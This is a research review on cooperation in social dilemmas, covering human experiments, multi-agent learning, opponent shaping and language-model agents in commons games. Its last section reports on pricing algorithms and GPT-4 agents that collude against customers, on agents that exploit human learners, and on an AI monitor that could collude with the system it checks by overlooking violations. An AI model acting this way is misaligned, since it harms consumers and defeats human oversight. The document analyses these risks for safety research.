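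Cooperation can survive random damage. In *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, people played a repeated four-person prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation reduced either the probability of damage or its size. They cooperated more, and more steadily, when cooperation reduced the probability. In *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* (2025), random variation in payoffs prevented the usual decline in cooperation over the rounds of a social dilemma, whether people faced separate risks or the same one. A wish to share risks therefore seems unlikely to explain the effect, since people who all suffer the same bad luck can't insure one another.

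### Showing or hiding the state

The prediction that state information can lower cooperation appears to be untested in people. No published experiment seems to have used a two-state social dilemma in which players influence the state and compared groups who could see the state with groups who couldn't.

The closest evidence comes from a game in which chance alone determines the state. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, had pairs of people act as competing firms that could collude by restricting output. Some pairs learned the level of demand before each choice, and others didn't. In both of these treatments, people saw what their rival had done. Each game lasted at least 30 rounds, with a 25% chance of ending after each further round. The treatments and their variants involved 464 people.

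The table shows a player's payoffs in one version, and how often both informed players colluded.

| Demand | Chance | Both collude | Expand against a colluder | Both expand | Informed pairs colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 26 | 43 | 12.5 | 43% |
| Medium | 60% | 7.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 56% |
| Low | 20% | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1 | 59% |

If δ is 0.75, permanent competition costs each firm about 16 in future profits. A firm that knows demand is high gains 17 by expanding, so it can't be trusted to collude, while a firm that doesn't know demand expects to gain only 6.7. Firms should therefore collude more when they don't know demand, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of price cuts in booms. In the laboratory, both players colluded in 51% of rounds when they knew demand and 59% when they didn't.

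These results fit the theory less closely than they appear to. With 30 guaranteed rounds, players in the early rounds had much more than 16 to lose, so they could have colluded even in booms. In another version, where collusion was an equilibrium at every level of demand, informed pairs still colluded less when demand was high (67%) than when it was low (77%). People seem to respond gradually to temptation rather than switching at a theoretical threshold.

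These figures come from an early presentation of the experiment, which concluded that information about demand didn't improve collusion and could even hamper it. The published article, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012), instead reports that this information may help collusion more than observing the rival does, especially as people gain experience. In both versions, collusion falls when people expect unusually high demand. It remains unclear from the two versions whether people collude more overall when they know demand.

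Forecasts can also help people cooperate. In Kloosterman's experiment on the asymmetric partnership game, two people worked on a joint project in each round, but only one of them benefited from it. Public signals indicated who was likely to benefit in future rounds, and people put in more effort when these signals were more informative. His theorem that better forecasts can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs doesn't apply here, because it requires all players to act alike, and these partners had opposite interests in each project.

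Studies of payoff information also have mixed results. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues, reports that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt if they could see the other player's possible payoffs as well as their own. The paper also describes a market experiment by Huck and colleagues (2017) in which some participants saw what each of their options would have earned against their partner's last action. This information raised cooperation during the first 30 rounds but lowered it from about round 150 until the experiment ended at round 600. Huck and colleagues suggest that the information made people less likely to adopt rules of thumb that support cooperation. A short experiment could therefore show the opposite of the long-run effect.

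Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Fiala and Suetens (2017) of public goods and collusion games. Showing people what others had chosen generally increased cooperation, while showing them what group members earned tended to reduce it, possibly because people then copy the defectors, who earn the most within a group. None of these studies gave people information about the changing state of a shared environment.

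Seeing the state could discourage cooperators. In *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, people who had cooperated were less likely to continue after they suffered damage, while defectors became more likely to start cooperating. The cooperators' reaction resembles Ambitious WSLS, whose users defect when mutual cooperation has failed to restore the environment. If people on a slowly recovering pasture react the same way, hiding its condition could keep them cooperating. But seeing the damage may also lead some defectors to cooperate.

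To test the prediction, experimenters would need to hide more than the state, because players can also infer it from past actions or from their earnings. In Vespa and Wilson's game, players who controlled the state could always work it out from their past actions. The slow-recovery game would be better, as long as participants learned their earnings only at the end.

The length of the game is another obstacle. In the models, the difference between informed and uninformed players comes largely from how they recover from mistakes. With an error rate of 1%, two people playing 20 rounds would make an average of 0.4 mistakes between them, so most pairs would make none. A laboratory test would need much longer games or a higher error rate, though a higher rate might remove the benefit of ignorance.

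## Artificial agents in social dilemmas

The learners in the earlier sections kept small tables of estimates in games with one or two states. Modern AI agents use neural networks and act in environments with too many situations to list, so it isn't obvious that the same theory describes them. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues argue in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025) that evolutionary theory and multi-agent learning each supply what the other lacks. Evolutionary models usually assume that agents copy whoever does best, which only makes sense if they can see one another's success and have the same goals. Agents from different companies may do neither. Multi-agent learning doesn't assume copying, but its simulations are slow, noisy and hard to interpret. Cooperation usually isn't a single action in these simulations, so agents have to discover a sequence of moves that amounts to it.

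Barfuss and colleagues analysed two learners in a public goods game to show what a combined approach can do. Each defector adds ten percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses. After a collapse, each agent loses 5 per round, and the environment has only a 1% chance of recovering each round. Using equations for average learning, they found that the agents always learn to defect if δ is below 0.7 and always learn to cooperate if it is above 0.85. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the agents start.

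Whether the agents cooperate also depends on their past. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised δ while the agents kept learning, cooperation took over at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until δ fell to 0.7. Near the boundary, two almost identical runs appeared stable for more than 200 steps before one moved to cooperation and the other to defection.

### Why deep learners exhaust shared resources

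In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues gave such learners a shared resource in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Their agents moved around a grid and earned a reward for each apple they collected. Apples grew back faster when more apples remained nearby, and a patch that the agents had stripped bare stayed bare until the next episode. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

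1. For about 900 episodes the agents were poor harvesters, and apples stayed plentiful.
2. Once they had become good at finding apples, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
3. From about episode 1,500 they made more use of a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

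The recovery came from agents fighting each other with the beam rather than restraining themselves. Without the beam, they learned to harvest much less sustainably. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did. So a large total harvest doesn't show that agents are cooperating.

The agents overharvest because an agent that leaves an apple loses that apple but shares the regrowth with the others. If twelve agents share the regrowth equally, leaving an apple benefits the agent only if it leads to more than twelve extra apples later.

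Deep learners can also fail to cooperate when cooperation is in their own interest. In one environment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents could harvest mushrooms that rewarded only themselves or ones that benefited others. Each agent would have gained by switching to the cooperative kind, yet agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning method, harvested almost only the selfish kind. The rewards for cooperating arrived many steps later, through what co-players went on to harvest, and the agents didn't learn to connect those rewards to their earlier choices. They learned to cooperate only when training added players gradually. This is a failure of learning rather than incentives, so the stability conditions for simple learners wouldn't predict it.

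Overharvesting remains a problem for artificial agents. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents using the two comparison methods left hardly any apples by the end of a game. Agents whose rewards included altruism and fairness kept earning at a steady rate, but changing agents' rewards in this way doesn't show whether self-interested agents can cooperate.

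### Shaping a partner's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the partner's learning into account. Each update has four steps:

1. The agent calculates its expected return V₁ from its own policy θ₁ and its partner's policy θ₂.
2. It predicts how the partner will change θ₂ next, assuming that the partner takes a step of size η in the direction that most increases the partner's own return V₂.
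3. It estimates what its own return will be after that step.
4. It changes θ₁ in the direction that increases this later return.

With one number for each policy, the direction of the change is

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

An ordinary learner uses only the first term. The second is the value to the agent of influencing what its partner learns.

Suppose Ann and Bea play many rounds of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Bea cooperates with probability y in every round. Ann cooperates with probability p if Bea cooperated in the previous round, and never otherwise. Ann then averages 3y − py per round, and Bea averages 3py − y. Let both probabilities be 0.5. If Bea's policy were fixed, raising p would lower Ann's average payoff at a rate of 0.5, so an ordinary learner in her position would reciprocate less.

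But Bea is learning too, and her next step is η(3p − 1). Raising p increases this step at a rate of 3η, and Bea's cooperation adds 3 − p = 2.5 to Ann's payoff, so the second term is 3η × 2.5 = 7.5η. At η = 0.1 it is 0.75, which exceeds the loss of 0.5, and Ann learns to reciprocate more.

In 50 training runs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found play consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time for pairs of LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agents and 20.8% for pairs of ordinary learners. LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and ordinary learners −1.98, where mutual cooperation gave −1 and mutual defection −2. Both kinds of agent calculated their returns exactly. When LOLA agents had to estimate their returns from experience, their rate of tit-for-tat play fell to 66.4%.

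Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA agents in a grid world called the Coin Game, where an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour.

### From extortion to cooperation

Influencing a partner's learning can lead to an unfair outcome. Bea's cooperation rises as long as p is above 1/3. If Ann keeps p at 0.4, Bea eventually learns to cooperate in every round, and Ann earns 2.6 per round while Bea earns 0.2. This is extortion, and Ann earns more from it than the 2 per round she would get from mutual cooperation.

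Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) how extortion can turn into cooperation. Agents that could observe their partners learning came to extort ordinary learners. When two such agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. But agents trained only with each other never escaped mutual defection. Training had to include ordinary learners, because they gave the other agents a reason to stop defecting.

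Their analysis also explains why LOLA agents do badly against each other when they look many learning steps ahead. Each acts as if its partner were an ordinary learner, so both try to extort.

Meulemans and colleagues then tested their method in a two-player game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Their agents divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods, and froze each other less often.

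More recent methods need less information about the partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which suits large neural networks and groups of more than two agents. Its effect resembles reciprocity: the method reinforces actions that help the other agents if an agent's own recent actions have turned out better than expected for it, and actions that hurt them if its recent actions have turned out worse.

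*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can learn to cooperate without a special learning rule. The agents were sequence models, the type of network behind language models, and played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half of their training games were against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one strategy. They were not told which opponent they faced, so they learned to infer their partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other again led to cooperation.

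When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start whom they were playing, the agents learned to defect. Ignorance of the partner therefore helped cooperation, as ignorance of the environment can. The benefit here comes from what the agents have to learn in training, which is a different cause from the one among imitators.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), by Lee, Wang and colleagues, goes a step further and lets training discover the learning rule itself. The resulting agent, DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and what it observes in play. It behaved very differently with different partners:

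| Partner in the prisoner's dilemma | DUOS cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, at the end of 50 matches | 16.4% | 92.9% |
| Copy of itself, in the final rounds | 99.8% | 99.8% |

To find out why the ordinary learner cooperated, Lee and colleagues replayed each run with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The ordinary learner then cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so its original cooperation was a response to how DUOS changed its policy over time.

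When Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against itself, they credited both copies with the pair's average payoff. This removes the conflict of interest, so the copies' cooperation is less surprising than it looks. In the more complex Coin Game, DUOS learned much as an ordinary learner does and came third of five methods.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models learn from human text before they play any game, so they don't start from random behaviour. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models play short two-player games. GPT-4 scored well in prisoner's dilemmas, but it never cooperated again after the other player defected once, much like a GRIM player. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes.

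In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied how cooperation changes over generations of agents. Agents could give resources to others, who received twice the amount given. Donors could see some of the recipient's past behaviour. The most successful agents in each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This resembles the imitation process in evolutionary models. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, but results varied between runs with the same model. All these models are now several generations old, so the experiments are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about present agents.

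### Language models and shared resources

The best-known test of language models in a commons is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version without discussion between agents. A pool holds up to 100 units of a resource such as fish. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and in each round every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100 units, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

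With five agents, taking 10 each leaves 50 units, and the pool then doubles to 100 again. Each agent can harvest 120 this way over 12 rounds. If one agent instead takes everything the other four leave, it gets 60 once and empties the pool. So an agent that expects the others to hold back should do the same until the last round, when it can take 60 without losing any later harvest. Until then, the game tests foresight and trust at least as much as unselfishness.

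Piatti and colleagues found that only a small fraction of models sustained a shared resource, and that most failures came from not reasoning about the long-term consequences of harvesting, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds that the larger closed models sustained the resource more often.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports less clear results from a GovSim-based experiment with newer models. The table shows how many rounds groups lasted on average in one of the experiment's games.

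| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 7.8 | Sonnet: 10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Nano: 7.6 | Mini: 10.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Flash: 2.8 | 122B: 9.8 |
| Mistral | Small 4: 9.4 | Large 3: 8.6 |

The larger model lasted longer in three of the four families, but the difference clearly exceeds the reported uncertainty only for Qwen.

Stronger reasoning can also reduce cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 study in which Piedrahita and colleagues had agents play public goods games with the option to join an institution that punished free-riders. Models built for reasoning opted out of costly punishment and contributed less than others, which lowered payoffs for everyone. Better calculation probably leads to restraint in GovSim, where an agent that destroys the pool early hurts itself, but to free-riding in a public goods game, where contributing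 always lowers an agent's own payoff in a single round.

The most demanding recent test is *OpenSocialJax* (2026), by Guo, Fang and colleagues. It hides the rules of the environment, and agents can't communicate. In its harvesting game, apples differ in colour and ripeness, and agents have to find out which are worth most and which grow back fastest. There are about 60 million possible sets of rules. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials on the same map, keeping notes from one trial to the next.

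Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. Every team eventually exhausted the apples, and only those two models clearly did better than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Even the strongest model reasoned explicitly about the dilemma in its notes but still either depleted the resource or let others exploit it. The experiment used three maps per game for each model, which is too few to rank the models precisely.

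In a second game, agents had to discover how to clean a river so that apples would grow. Most models improved between the first trial and the second, but fewer and fewer agents cleaned. When Guo and colleagues mixed five different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, though this left it worse off. No single agent could save the apples in the harvesting game, because one agent's restraint can't replace everyone else's.

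### What agents know about the resource and each other

None of these language-model experiments compares groups that see the state of the resource with groups that don't. *OpenSocialJax* hides the rules from all agents, and agents in the GovSim version described above see both the pool and everyone's past harvests. Even if the pool were hidden in GovSim, agents could work out its level from the harvests unless regrowth were partly random.

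In *Gossip Agents* (2026), Wu varied how much reinforcement learners knew about each other's conduct. The learners formed opinions of the agents they could see and averaged them with the opinions of everyone within a given distance. Opinions are private when that distance is zero and shared by the whole population when it is infinite. Wu used a prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing groups and an apple-harvesting game like the one in Perolat and colleagues' study. The distance affected cooperation in both games. In the harvesting game, sharing opinions raised total rewards and led to more peaceful and sustainable behaviour.

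In Wu's experiment, however, a good reputation directly increased an agent's reward. In the theory of indirect reciprocity, reputation matters only because it affects how others treat an agent. The result therefore shows that spreading opinions can make a reward for good conduct more effective, but not that learners would develop reciprocity without that reward.

Agents may not need to reveal much to each other to cooperate. In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (2025), Jin, Wei and Montana let agents suggest actions to one another without sharing their rewards or policies. These agents did about as well as agents trained with methods that share more. But they were trying to maximize the group's total return, so they had a reason to follow suggestions that self-interested agents might ignore.

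### What designers can take from the theory

Four pieces of advice follow from the models in this report, and researchers have tested them on artificial agents to very different degrees.

| Advice | Reason | Tests on artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents equal access to information about the state | A well-informed agent can exploit a poorly informed one | Simple Q-learners only |
| Make the consequences of defection follow quickly | Early damage deters defectors | Indirect: PPO learners missed rewards that came many steps later |
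| Tolerate occasional mistakes | Players who never forgive can't restore cooperation | Q-learners that explore, and GPT-4 in short games |
| Keep public records of conduct | Reputations fail when observers disagree | Wu's learners, whose rewards depended on reputation |

Agents can have equal access to information without having full access. In the models where ignorance helped, everyone was equally ignorant, and problems arose when one side knew more. The safest conclusion is that designers should avoid giving some agents more information than others, and should test whether showing everyone the state helps in their particular environment.

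Fast feedback also has a drawback, because it punishes accidents, which agents often cause when they explore. In the models, cooperation does best when the environment reacts at once but can recover.

Public records of past conduct may interfere with agents' training. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate because they had to find out for themselves whom they were facing. A record differs from a label that identifies a partner's strategy, but it could still reduce the need to learn this skill. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents do better when they receive such records only after training than when they have them throughout.

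### When cooperation is collusion

The main objection to making agents more cooperative is that they may cooperate with each other at people's expense. In the earlier example of two firms, charging the monopoly price in a slump solves the firms' social dilemma and earns them 1, but it costs their customers 1.5, so society as a whole loses.

Pricing algorithms can reach this outcome without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learners set prices in simulated markets. The learners couldn't communicate, yet they typically obtained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. They also showed the pattern of punishment and forgiveness that sustains cooperation in repeated games. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both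 then gradually returned to high prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues found signs of the same effect among German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went.

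Some of this collusion may be an artefact of poor learning. Like the Q-learners that cooperate only because they explore too little, sellers may keep prices high because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Such prices could fall as algorithms improve. But poor learning doesn't explain sellers that punish price cuts, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can learn a strategy that makes undercutting unprofitable.

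Another reply is that refusing to build cooperative agents wouldn't prevent collusion, since the standard algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used learned to collude even though nobody had designed it to cooperate. Designers can still control the environment. In a market, they could apply the advice above in reverse, for example by delaying information about competitors' prices so that sellers can't respond quickly to a price cut. The theory gives no general rule here either, because less information about demand can help a cartel.

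*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate although people want them to, from collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. Both can involve the same skills, so a test that only measures how often agents cooperate can't distinguish a desirable system from a harmful one. Designers first have to ask who is harmed and whether that harm is included in the agents' payoffs.

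Learning-aware agents can also exploit people directly. A customer who adjusts to what has worked so far is in the same position as the ordinary learner that DUOS exploited, so agents that cooperate fully with copies of themselves could still exploit that customer.

Collusion is also a concern outside markets. Some proposals for making AI safer rely on one system checking another, and Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a threat to them. A checker that keeps meeting the same system is in a repeated game, and both could gain if the checker overlooked violations. Hammond and colleagues note that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and they recommend testing groups of agents for collusion as well as for the ability to cooperate.
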